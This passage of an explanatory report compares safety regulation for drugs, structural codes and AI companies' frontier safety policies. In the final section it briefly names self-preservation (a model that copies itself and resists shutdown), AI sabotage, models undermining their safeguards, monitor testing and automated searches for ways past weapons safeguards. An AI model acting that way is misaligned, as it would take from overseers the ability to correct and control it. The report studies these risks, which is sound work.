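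By then many doctors were already prescribing indinavir and similar drugs in combination. US deaths from AIDS fell by more than 40% between 1996 and 1997. If the FDA had waited for the trial, patients would have lost most of a year of access while the disease was killing more than 30,000 Americans annually. The surrogate worked because the drug attacked the virus that causes the damage.

Aducanumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, was a much harder case. It clears plaques of the protein amyloid from the brain, and many scientists believed amyloid drives the disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two trials of the same design with about 1,640 patients in each, and stopped both in March 2019 after an early analysis predicted failure. After more data came in, one trial showed that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22%, or 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other, patients on the high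 dose did slightly worse than those on placebo. Brain scans showed swelling in about 35% of patients on the high dose.

In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The agency still approved aducanumab in June 2021, but it switched to accelerated approval and relied on the reduction in plaque, which it had not asked the advisers to assess as a surrogate. Three members of the advisory committee resigned, including one who had not voted because he had worked on an aducanumab trial. Another was Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who co-wrote three of the cancer studies described above, so he is both a critic of accelerated approval and one of the main researchers documenting its results.

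The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial of aducanumab. In 2022 Medicare decided to cover the drug only for patients in clinical trials, and few people took it. Biogen dropped the drug for business reasons in January 2024 and ended the trial, so nobody found out whether the drug helps.

Amyloid may be a better surrogate than this history suggests. Lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 patients, though critics doubt that patients would notice the difference of 0.45 points. The FDA again relied on amyloid when it granted lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023, but this time the drug's makers had already finished that trial. The agency granted full approval six months later.

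### Whether anyone finishes the trial and acts on it

Tibau and colleagues found that, among converted cancer approvals, the median wait for conversion was 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was under way at approval and 5.6 years if it was not. Some of this gap probably reflects differences between the drugs rather than when their trials started. Companies have more reason to start trials early for drugs they expect to work, and drugs that extended survival also reached conversion sooner. But a late start could itself cause delay, because once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, and its maker earns money while the question stays open.

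Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows that an early start can fail too. The FDA approved it in February 2011 for women who had already had one premature baby. In a trial of 463 such women, 36% of those who took the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. Birth before 37 weeks was only a surrogate for the babies' health, so the FDA wanted evidence that the babies were healthier.

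The confirmatory trial had begun in 2009, before the approval. After the approval, American women could get the drug from their doctors, so the company recruited most of the trial's 1,700 participants abroad, many of them in Russia and Ukraine. The results arrived in March 2019. Birth before 35 weeks occurred in 11.0% of the Makena group and 11.5% of the placebo group, and the babies were no healthier.

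The FDA then took four years to remove Makena. Its advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal in October 2019, and its drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later. The company refused and asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The advisers then voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the FDA withdrew the drug in April 2023, 12 years after approving it.

The company argued that the women in the second trial had been at much lower risk than those in the first, so the drug might still help American women at high risk. This was a fair objection, and it probably explains why the first vote was so close. The original approval had put the burden of proof on the company, but during the dispute it fell in practice on the FDA. Doctors kept prescribing a drug whose only large trial had found no benefit. The procedure Congress created in 2022 should shorten such disputes, but an agency still has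 to choose to start one.

### Treatments for a single patient

Confirmatory trials need enough patients to enrol. KJ, a baby boy, was born with a rare deficiency that prevents the liver from processing protein properly. His doctors had a gene-editing treatment made for his mutation. RAPS (2025), a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, reports that the FDA processed the application within a week, and that after three doses KJ could process protein in his diet and his condition improved.

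Prasad and Makary (2025), in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, used KJ's treatment as the model for a new route to approval, which the FDA's draft guidance of February 2026 then set out. As Arnold & Porter describe the draft, a developer has to establish five things:

1. A specific genetic, cellular or molecular fault causes the disease.
2. The treatment acts on that fault or close to it.
3. Doctors know how the disease develops in untreated patients.
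4. The treatment reached its target, for example by making the intended edit.
5. Patients got better.

Knowledge of how the disease progresses untreated replaces the comparison group. If a disease always gets worse without treatment, but a child improves after an edit that demonstrably worked, there are few other explanations for the improvement. This reasoning is much weaker if the disease comes and goes or the improvement is small. The FDA also expects results strong enough to rule out chance, even with only a handful of patients.

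The legal standard is still one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, but the draft widens what can meet it. *Rare Disease in Focus at FDA* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) notes that the first trial in people can be the main evidence for approval. Each patient's condition before treatment can serve as the comparison. Once the FDA has licensed one version of a gene-editing product, the developer may be able to add versions for other mutations based on their shared mechanism. In October 2026, the agency issued a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*, on licence applications for such products and their management after approval, and neither draft is binding.

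Much of the checking is left until after approval. Under Prasad and Makary's proposal, developers must find out whether the effect lasts, look for edits in the wrong places, watch for harm and study how treated children grow and develop, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Outlines Plausible Mechanism Approval Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2025). Arnold & Porter point out that the February draft gives few details of how this would work. Follow-up matters more here than for a pill because withdrawing a gene-editing treatment protects future patients but cannot undo edits in people already treated.

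Critics mostly accept the route for patients like KJ but worry about how far it will extend. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe note that the draft requires developers to justify why a randomised trial is infeasible, while FDA leaders have talked of using the framework for common diseases. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (ISPE, 2026) asked the FDA to specify when evidence from one mutation stops applying to another, and to warn that hitting the target does not by itself confirm a benefit. Aducanumab supports that warning because it hit its target and cleared the plaque without a confirmed benefit to patients.

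Companies, by contrast, worry that the FDA will be too strict. In the year before the draft appeared, the agency turned down several treatments for rare diseases that relied on similar comparisons with untreated patients, and asked for randomised trials instead. Ropes & Gray's lawyers therefore doubt whether the agency will be as flexible with real applications as it is in its guidance.

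## How does a new material or method enter a structural code?

Engineers usually build only one copy of a tower or bridge, and they can't load it until it breaks to find out how strong it is. They therefore rely on calculation more than on testing, as Bruce Ellingwood, an engineer who helped rebuild the US rules around probability, explains in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*. A structural code specifies which calculations engineers must do and how much safety margin they must leave.

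### Who writes the rules

States and cities regulate construction in the United States, and most base their rules on a model code, which has no legal force until a government enacts it. The main model code is the International Building Code (IBC). The International Code Council (ICC), a private non-profit, publishes a new edition every three years.

ICC committees hear proposed changes in public and vote on them. Critics can then submit comments for a second hearing, and the council's governmental members, mostly officials who enforce building rules, cast the final votes online. Manufacturers may propose changes and argue for them, but they have no final vote. Each state or city then decides whether to adopt the new edition and may amend the text first.

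The IBC refers to other documents for most of the engineering. Its rules on loads come from ASCE 7, an American Society of Civil Engineers standard that covers the building's own weight, snow, wind, earthquakes, floods and fire. A committee revises the standard every six years under an accredited consensus process, according to Building Safety Journal's *Release of ASCE/SEI 7-22 brings important changes to structural loading standard* (2021). Separate committees write the standards for calculating the strength of steel, concrete and timber. To enter the code, a new material needs an accepted method for calculating its strength, so that engineers can compare that strength with the same loads they use for other materials.

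### The reliability index

Nobody knows the exact strength of a beam or the exact load it will carry. Some batches of steel are stronger than others, and some winters bring more snow. The reliability index is the distance between expected strength and expected load, measured in standard deviations of the difference. A standard deviation measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average, and its square is the variance. If strength and load vary independently, the formula is:

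index = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

Suppose a beam's strength averages 250 units with a standard deviation of 30. The heaviest load it will meet in 50 years averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 40. Then:

(250 − 100) / √(30² + 40²) = 150 / 50 = 3.0

If both quantities follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the load has a probability of about 0.00135 of exceeding the strength, or 1 in 740.

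Now suppose the beam consists of a new material whose strength varies more than its makers realise. The average is still 250, but the true standard deviation is 60:

150 / √(60² + 40²) = 150 / 72.1 ≈ 2.08

The probability of failure is now about 0.019, or 1 in 53, 14 times higher. A few tests may give a fair idea of a material's average strength, but engineers need many more, on ordinary factory output, to learn how much the strength varies.

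The index also depends on which failure modes engineers include in the calculation. If they leave one out, the index can stay high even when the structure is in danger of failing that way.

### Targets taken from existing buildings

Until the 1960s, committees chose safety factors by judgement. For example, a committee might require engineers to keep the stress in steel below 60% of the level at which it bends permanently, which gives a safety factor of 5/3. Ellingwood writes that nobody knew what risk of failure this implied. In 1979 he, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell set out to choose the factors using the reliability index instead. The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) published their work in 1980.

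They began by calculating the index for beams, columns and walls that met the codes of the day. Some typical results were:

| Existing design | Main load | Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steel beam | People and contents | 2.5 |
| Steel beam | Snow | 2.9 |
| Concrete beam | People and contents | 2.8 |
| Concrete beam | Snow | 3.1 |
| Glued-timber beam | People and contents | 2.2–2.6 |
| Brick wall, inspected during building | People and contents | 7.4 |
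| The same wall, not inspected | People and contents | 4.7 |
| Steel beam in Boston | Earthquake | 2.0 |
| Steel beam in Los Angeles | Earthquake | 1.5 |

The team then picked targets in the range of common designs that engineers agreed were satisfactory. They chose 3.0 for weight and snow, 2.5 for combinations with wind and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes. Finally, they looked for a single set of load factors that would bring new designs close to these targets. For an ordinary floor they arrived at:

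design load = 1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load

Dead load is the weight of the structure itself. Live load is the people and furniture, and it gets the larger factor because it varies more. With factors of 1.2 for dead load and 1.6 for live load, a beam that carries 50 units of each must be able to resist 60 + 80 = 140 units after the designer has reduced its calculated strength to allow for uncertainty about the material. Designers can apply these factors without calculating probabilities.

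The team still relied heavily on judgement. The calculations supported a factor of about 1.1 for dead load, but the team used 1.2 because they doubted that the profession would accept a lower number. They also could not firmly explain why buildings seemed less reliable against wind and earthquakes than against weight. Their method ignored some sources of strength, such as outer walls that share the load, so the gap might not be real. They kept the gap in the targets because buildings did not seem to be having problems, and left the profession to justify or close it.

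The team called the resulting failure probabilities "notional" because engineers should use them to compare designs, not to predict how often buildings will fail. Their approach resembles Starr's attempt to infer acceptable risk from accident statistics, but it had a firmer basis because engineers knew these structures in detail. Even so, a satisfactory record can't show whether buildings are just safe enough or much stronger than they need to be. The approach also requires a stock of trusted structures, which a new material lacks, and a frontier model has no equivalent.

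The load standard's committee adopted the factors in 1982, and the standard has been called ASCE 7 since 1985. The 2022 edition still sets a target index of 3.0 for parts of ordinary buildings that bend before they break. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* gives the corresponding failure probability as 3 in 100,000 per year. Over 50 years this comes to about 0.0015, close to the 0.00135 in the first example.

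Buildings whose failure would endanger more people have a stricter target of 1.25 in 100,000 per year, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Are Target Performance Objectives Consistent with Recent Damage Observations?*. The earthquake target is looser, allowing a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, or about 2 in 10,000 per year. This is nearly seven times the target for a part of an ordinary building under other loads, although the collapse of a whole building is much worse.

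Nobody has observed failure rates this low directly. At 3 in 100,000 per year, a building would fail about once in 30,000 years. US snow records cover well under 150 years, and in many places less than 50, so engineers fit a curve to the recorded snow and extend it far beyond the data.

Snow also shows how long an accepted factor can be wrong. The 1980 team derived the snow factor of 1.6 by averaging across eight places, and engineers used it nationwide for about 40 years. It suited Minneapolis, where snow is heavy every winter and the worst winter is not much worse than a typical one. It was too low for Baltimore, which usually gets little snow but occasionally gets a great deal. When researchers calculated loads place by place for the 2022 edition, Baltimore's design figure for snow on the ground rose from 40 pounds per square foot to 60. For two sample buildings with light metal roofs,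 this added only about 1% to the total cost. Baltimore County had already noticed the problem and set a higher roof load.

### Materials the code does not cover

A manufacturer can seek approval for a new product without waiting for the code to change. Under section 104.11 of the IBC, a local building official may approve an alternative material if it is at least equivalent to what the code prescribes in quality, strength, effectiveness, fire resistance, durability and safety. The person who wants to use the material has to prove the equivalence.

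Few local officials can judge a new polymer on their own, so many rely on reports from the ICC Evaluation Service, a subsidiary of the ICC. STRUCTURE magazine's *Evaluation of Innovative Building Products* explains how the service writes these reports. The key document is a set of acceptance criteria, which lists the tests a type of product must pass.

Ekenel, De Caso y Basalo and Nanni (2021), in *Fiber-reinforced polymer reinforcement for concrete members*, describe the route for one such product. Builders normally put steel bars in concrete, but steel rusts, especially near the sea. Bars of glass or basalt fibre set in plastic do not. Engineers had used fibre bars in buildings and bridges for three decades, yet neither the IBC nor the concrete standard it refers to covered them as a replacement for steel. Approval went through six steps:

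1. An interested company applied, and the service confirmed that the code did not already cover the product.
2. Producers, academics and others helped to draft acceptance criteria, which the service posted for public comment.
3. A committee of building officials heard objections in public and voted, with a simple majority enough to pass.
4. Manufacturers could then send in results from an accredited laboratory, along with details of how they control quality.
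5. The service reviews these and publishes a report, and independent inspectors visit each factory at least once a year.
6. The local official decides whether to accept the report for a particular building.

The criteria for structural bars took effect in October 2020. They require tests of strength, resistance to harsh environments and performance in fire, and they restrict the bars to buildings in the two lowest earthquake categories. The approval is therefore limited roughly to uses the evidence supports. Meanwhile, the American Concrete Institute was writing a full design code for the bars, which it published in 2022.

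The equivalence test can miss useful properties of a familiar material that nobody thought to list. Steel stretches a long way before it breaks, so an overloaded concrete beam reinforced with it sags and cracks visibly before failing. Fibre bars stay springy until they snap, so they can match steel's strength and still give less warning. Engineers knew about this difference, and designers have to compensate for it with extra margin, but the next new material may differ in ways engineers don't know about.

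It is also hard to say how effective the route is, because Ekenel works for the evaluation service and neither article reports how often approved products fail in use.

For an unusual structure, as opposed to a product, peer review serves some of the same purpose. ASCE 7 allows designers to justify a structure with their own analysis and tests instead of the standard calculations, but they must submit the results to the local authority and to independent reviewers.

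### Tall timber buildings

Cross-laminated timber is a panel of boards glued together in crosswise layers, thick enough to serve as a wall or floor. Engineers call this and similar products mass timber. Before 2021 the International Building Code limited heavy timber buildings to 85 feet and, for most uses, six storeys. In late 2015, at the request of the American Wood Council, a trade association, the International Code Council set up a committee to study taller timber buildings. Stephen DiGiovanni, a fire protection engineer from Clark County, Nevada, led it, and its members included code officials, fire officials and industry representatives, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Historic Action by ICC Follows Ad Hoc Committee Recommendations*.

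The committee started from six fire-safety objectives. The most demanding was that a building should not collapse even if its contents burned out completely with no sprinklers working. The others covered escape routes, access for firefighters, the reliability of sprinklers, and the spread of fire to or from neighbouring buildings. Tall timber buildings would have to meet the same structural rules as any other building for wind, earthquakes and other loads.

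*Compartment Fire Testing of a Two-Story Mass Timber Building* (Zelinka, Hasburgh and colleagues, 2018) reports five full-scale fire tests run to support the committee's work. The test building had a furnished one-bedroom flat on each floor, joined by corridors and a stairwell. The tests differed mainly in how much timber was left bare rather than covered with gypsum board.

| Test | Bare timber | Sprinklers | Result |
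| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | None | No significant charring of the timber after three hours |
| 2 | About 30% of the ceilings in the living room and bedroom | None | Bare timber largely stopped burning once the contents had burned |
| 3 | One wall in each of the two rooms | None | The same as in test 2 |
| 4 | All timber in both rooms | Working normally | One sprinkler controlled the fire |
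| 5 | All timber in both rooms | Water held back for 23 minutes | Sprinklers quickly controlled the fire |

The bare timber stopped burning because a layer of char formed and insulated the wood beneath while the room cooled. The fires were severe but stayed in the flats where they started. However, the researchers never let a fire burn itself out in a flat where all the timber was bare.

The committee proposed three new types of construction. For offices with sprinklers, the limits were:

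| Type | Bare timber | Fire rating of the main frame | Height limit | Storeys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IV-A | None | 3 hours | 270 feet | 18 |
| IV-B | Limited areas | 2 hours | 180 feet | 12 |
| IV-C | Most surfaces | 2 hours | 85 feet | 9 |

A fire rating is how long a part of a building withstands a standard furnace test. The new code allowed more storeys for Type IV-C, the least tested arrangement, but did not raise the old height limit.

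The committee based the limits on those for an existing building type rather than directly on the fires. Its proposals, in the International Code Council's *High rise sprinkler water supply*, show that it matched Type IV-B with a type of concrete or steel building that has the same basic fire rating and a 180-foot height limit. It multiplied that height by 1.5 for Type IV-A, because that type's timber is fully covered and its frame has a higher rating. It then adjusted the figures for each use by "professional judgment", setting much lower limits for hospitals.

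Critics at the public hearings said that the heights lacked a technical basis. The committee replied in the International Code Council's *ICC Ad Hoc Committee on Tall Wood Buildings Responds to Concerns Raised* (2018). It had first considered 360 feet and 24 storeys, and had cut this after early feedback. It also calculated how high one fire engine can pump water. The engine supplies 300 pounds per square inch, the highest hose outlet needs 100, and each foot of height uses up 0.433:

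(300 − 100) / 0.433 ≈ 462 feet

A limit of 270 feet is well below this. But the calculation applies equally to a concrete tower, so it can't justify limiting timber to 18 storeys rather than 12 or 24.

Critics also objected that a two-storey mock-up could not represent an 18-storey building. The committee answered that a fire in a closed flat behaves the same way on any floor. This answer uses safety theory to predict an untested case from an understanding of how fires burn, but it holds only while the fire stays in the flat. Others wanted tests with wind. The committee said that wind would make results hard to reproduce, that standard tests of other materials don't include it, and that open windows had already given the fires plenty of air.

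The most specific objection concerned the glue in cross-laminated timber. If the glue softens, charred layers can fall off and expose fresh wood, and the fire can grow again. For *Fire Safety Challenges of Tall Wood Buildings*, Hoehler, Su and colleagues had burned six furnished rooms built of this timber to measure how much it adds to a fire. After a further round of comments, the International Code Council's *ICC Ad Hoc Committee on Tall Wood Buildings Responds to Concerns Raised* cited a stricter 2018 product standard for the glue. Researchers had repeated the earlier fire tests with panels that met the standard, and the panels performed as intended.

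That reply dealt with the mechanism the critics had named. Several other replies said, in effect, that concrete and steel buildings have the same problem. Most fire ladders can't reach above the seventh floor of any tower, for example. That is a fair answer if the aim is only to match existing buildings, but it is weaker where timber differs, because a timber frame can add fuel to the fire. The committee did add some protections for this reason. Timber towers of Types IV-A and IV-B over 120 feet must have connections to two water mains, which other buildings need only above 420 feet. Once construction passes the sixth storey, builders may not add another floor until every floor more than four levels below has at least one layer of the required fire protection.

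The wood industry was heavily involved in this process. The American Wood Council asked for the committee and helped pay for the fire tests, according to ENR's *Mass-Timber Furnished Apartments Fare Well in Fire Tests*. But a federal laboratory hosted the tests, the objections and replies are public, and government officials cast the final votes. They approved all 14 proposals, and the ICC announced the results in February 2019.

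States did not have to repeat the research. A proposal published by the Washington State Building Code Council (2019) relied on the committee's two years of work and its fire tests. Reusing the evidence saves a lot of effort, but any mistake in it would spread to every place that adopts the rules. WoodWorks (2026), a wood industry body, reports that some jurisdictions have adopted the provisions unchanged and others have adopted them with local amendments.

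The 2021 edition allowed Type IV-B flats to have bare timber ceilings covering only 20% of the floor area, partly because the laboratory's exhaust hood could not handle larger fires, as STRUCTURE magazine explains, and partly because the panels of the time performed less well in fire. Brandon, Sjöström and colleagues (2020), in *Fire Safe implementation of visible mass timber in tall buildings*, ran five four-hour tests in Sweden with panels that met the newer US standard. In the tests behind the code change, the rooms kept cooling after the fire peaked, even with the whole ceiling bare. The 2024 edition raised the ceiling limit to 100% but left the limit for bare walls at 40% of the floor area, although two of the tests had gone well with 78%.

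This change has been controversial. The Softwood Lumber Board's *2027 I-Code Wins Keep Wood Products Competitive* reports that the American Wood Council defeated a proposal to roll it back during work on the 2027 edition.

### Tacoma Narrows

Accepted methods can also fail after years of success. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 with a main span of 2,800 feet, the third longest in the world. State engineers had planned to stiffen its deck with trusses 25 feet deep. Leon Moisseiff, a leading bridge designer, replaced them with solid girders 8 feet deep, which made the bridge cheaper and more graceful.

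Moisseiff had good reasons for his design. He based it on deflection theory, which engineers had used since the Manhattan Bridge of 1909. According to this theory, the weight of a long span and its cables provides much of the stiffness that holds the deck steady under traffic, so a longer bridge needs relatively less stiffening. Designers treated wind as a steady sideways push, and the bridge could resist a much stronger push than it ever received.

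The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge began to twist on 7 November 1940, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. The twisting changed the flow of air around the deck, and the air pushed the deck further in the direction it was already moving. Each cycle drew more energy from the wind. The main span broke up within about an hour, but nobody died.

The design theory had left out the motion that destroyed the bridge, so a larger margin against steady wind pressure would not by itself have protected it. Similarly, a higher dose of TGN1412 in monkeys would probably not have exposed its danger to people. Wind had already wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and the new deck had rippled visibly since its construction. Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor, was testing models of the bridge to find a remedy when it fell.

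Afterwards, designers of long suspension bridges began routinely testing models in wind tunnels. They must now show that dangerous twisting would start only at wind speeds well above any likely at the site. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950 after such tests, has a wider deck and open trusses 33 feet deep. Engineers also stiffened the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, whose deck was similarly slender.

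### Northridge

The Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles on 17 January 1994 exposed a different kind of gap. Engineers had considered welded steel frames among the safest structures in an earthquake, because steel can bend a long way without breaking. They had expected the beams to bend near the columns and absorb the energy of the shaking. The building code used in California listed a standard welded connection between beam and column that designers could use without testing.

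No steel-framed building of this type collapsed, and many looked undamaged. But when inspectors removed ceilings and fireproofing, they found cracked connections in more than 100 buildings. Some connections had broken with little or no sign that the beam had bent first.

Much of the evidence for the connection came from laboratory tests that began around 1970 and used beams about 18 to 24 inches deep. By the 1990s, designers were using fewer but larger connections, often with beams about 36 inches deep. The top and bottom edges of a deep beam must stretch more than those of a shallow one when both bend through the same angle. Thicker steel also needs larger welds, which have more room for flaws. Builders had also switched to a faster welding method that often left more brittle metal. Each change looked like ordinary progress, and nobody had tested them all together at full size.

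Some connections had broken early in laboratory tests, but researchers could blame poor workmanship. In 1993 Engelhardt and Husain published tests in which the standard connection performed erratically, but the earthquake came only weeks later.

In September 1994 officials removed the standard connection from the code by an emergency change. Designers then had to show by tests or calculations that their connections would work. The federal government paid for a six-year research programme, which led to new designs, tougher welds and better inspection. Under the current steel standard, a connection for the most demanding type of frame must survive repeated sideways movement of up to 4% of a storey's height. The test beam must also be at least 90% as deep as the beam in the building, which limits how far engineers may extrapolate from a test.

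### Failures that follow success

*Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (Sibly and Walker, 1977) argued that structural failures follow a pattern. When a type of structure is new, its designers are careful and test a lot. As it succeeds, later designers make it longer, lighter or cheaper, and give less attention to the assumptions behind the early designs. Eventually an effect too small to matter in the first structures brings down a later one.

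Sibly and Walker looked at four bridge failures: the Dee in England (1847), the Tay in Scotland (1879), Quebec (1907) and Tacoma Narrows (1940). These were 32, 28 and 33 years apart. Several large steel box-girder bridges collapsed around 1970, another 30 years later. Sibly and Walker suggested that 30 years is about the time it takes for one generation of engineers to replace another and for knowledge of the original limits to fade.

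Quebec and Tacoma Narrows fit the argument well. Quebec's designers lengthened its main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly recalculating its weight. The later Northridge case also fits, because engineers had used a connection in larger sizes than the evidence justified. Ellingwood writes in his history for NIST that safety factors based on experience work well while a technology changes slowly, but that engineers occasionally become overconfident and go beyond what they know.

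But the evidence for a general law is thin. Sibly and Walker started from famous failures, so they did not count the designs that engineers stretched just as far without harm. The George Washington Bridge of 1931, for example, nearly doubled the record span and still stands. The failures had other causes too, and the official inquiry into the Tay disaster blamed bad construction and maintenance as well as bad design. The 30-year cycle also depends on which accidents are included. Some writers later extended it to London's Millennium Bridge, which did not collapse but closed in 2000 because it swayed under pedestrians.

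The mechanism is more convincing than the timetable. Engineers can use it whenever they extend a design, by checking which effects grow with size and whether anyone has tested them at the new size. The 2024 change to the timber code does fairly well on this check because it followed new fire tests with bare ceilings rather than a few years without a disaster. The 18-storey limit does less well because it depends on fires in a two-storey building and on a multiplier that nobody derived from a test.

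## What do AI companies' safety policies require before training or release?

No US agency has to approve a frontier model before a company trains or releases it, so the main requirements come from safety policies that AI companies have written for themselves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, originally proposed such policies, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025.

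Each policy's central promise is that if a model reaches a capability threshold, the company will have stated safeguards in place before going further. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must protect such a model's weights against theft, and it must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

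This form of commitment lets a company build a model without proving that its safeguards work, as long as the model is too weak to do the harm in question. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its confidence in releasing models had so far rested on the models' own limitations. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, that reason no longer applies and safety depends on the safeguards. The commitment therefore works only if the company notices in time that a model has crossed the threshold.

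### Where the thresholds lie

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the most capable public models, and they have set thresholds for different dangers:

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | High and Critical | Tracked and critical levels, which also cover nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | None | High and Critical | Critical level |
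| Manipulation of people | None | None | Critical level |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Critical levels |
| Misaligned AI | One threshold | None of its own | Tracked level |

Anthropic's thresholds come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google DeepMind's come from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The latest published version of OpenAI's safety rules dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was replacing them because they no longer fitted the systems it was building.

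Anthropic and OpenAI define their weapons thresholds in similar ways. A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher threshold if it can replace the specialists, perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. OpenAI's High threshold covers helping novices with known weapons, while its Critical threshold covers helping experts with new ones or carrying out the whole process without human help.

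OpenAI measures how much a model helps relative to the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed dates stop the thresholds from drifting upwards as other companies release stronger models.

The thresholds for automated AI research are harder to define. Anthropic worries that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that all the other dangers arrive quickly. A model crosses its threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a normal year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient:

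3 × 3 = 9 times the effective scale

Two years of progress in one would then mean:

9 × 9 = 81 times the effective scale

OpenAI's Critical threshold has a similar pair of tests. A model meets it if it is a better research scientist than any human, or if, for several months in a row, it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold would not be crossed if AI did much of the work but overall progress stayed steady because other sources of progress had slowed. It argues that a steady trend gives little reason to expect runaway acceleration. This is plausible, but it means a company could hand over most of its research to AI systems without crossing the threshold, as long as those systems could not yet replace the whole staff.

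### Detecting a crossing

OpenAI first runs automated tests, having decided in advance which scores would be warning signs. Its testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and they give it the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may find better ways to draw them out. If the scores are worrying or unclear, its safety advisers can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials or reviews by outside experts.

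Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before it reaches a critical level. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. If they think it is still far from that level, they may change the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards. This makes sense if a test turned out to be too easy, but it also lets the staff who respond to an alert change the threshold that triggered it.

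Some thresholds depend heavily on judgement. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

Companies also choose which dangers to cover based on how well they understand them. OpenAI sets thresholds only for harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. It keeps a separate list of dangers that need more research, such as a model that copies itself and resists being shut down. OpenAI says its accounts of how such a model would cause harm are not yet mature enough to set a threshold.

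An immature safety theory therefore leads to a weaker rule. The FDA, by contrast, advises a larger safety factor for a drug that acts on a target untested in people. OpenAI partly compensates for its weaker rule by requiring more evidence once a model has crossed another threshold. For example, if the model can also undermine its safeguards, OpenAI must show that the safeguards still work.

### What the company must show

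For a model at the High level, OpenAI must show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff list the plausible ways the harm could happen, match safeguards to each, report how well the safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk.

Against misuse, OpenAI may argue that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Against misalignment, it may argue that the model can't carry out the harm alone, that it has good values or reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems oversee it well, or that it lacks the access it would need. Some of the suggested tests are quite demanding, such as training a model to misbehave to see whether the monitors catch it.

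But OpenAI only has to cover the "plausible known" routes to harm. An equally careful list for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge would have included steady wind but not the twisting that destroyed the bridge.

Google DeepMind requires a safety case for models that reach its critical levels. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Models that reach only a tracked level get a lighter assessment. The company added tracked levels in April 2026 to catch smaller risks earlier.

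Anthropic uses a similar idea but divides responsibility differently. At each threshold, its policy sets out a "strong argument" that every frontier developer should be able to make. It then lists separately what Anthropic will do whatever other companies decide:

| Threshold | Every developer should argue strongly that | Anthropic alone plans to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model | Keep its safeguards at least as strong as they are now |
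| New chemical or biological weapons | The same is true of better-funded groups | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on the main threats |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely | Report on its systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk |
| Automated research | No user or insider could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one by itself | Research better security, log critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish reports that outsiders review |

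The gap between the industry standard and Anthropic's own plan is widest for automated research. The standard covers threats from a developer's own chief executive as well as from attackers backed by leading states. Anthropic's plan consists mostly of research, testing and record-keeping, and the company writes that it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. It expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and misaligned AI, but does not guarantee that either.

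Anthropic sets more detailed targets in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap. It grades itself on these targets but doesn't treat them as binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met one of them early, by building an automated system to find ways past its biological-weapons safeguards. The target was to do at least as well as the outside hackers Anthropic pays for finding them.

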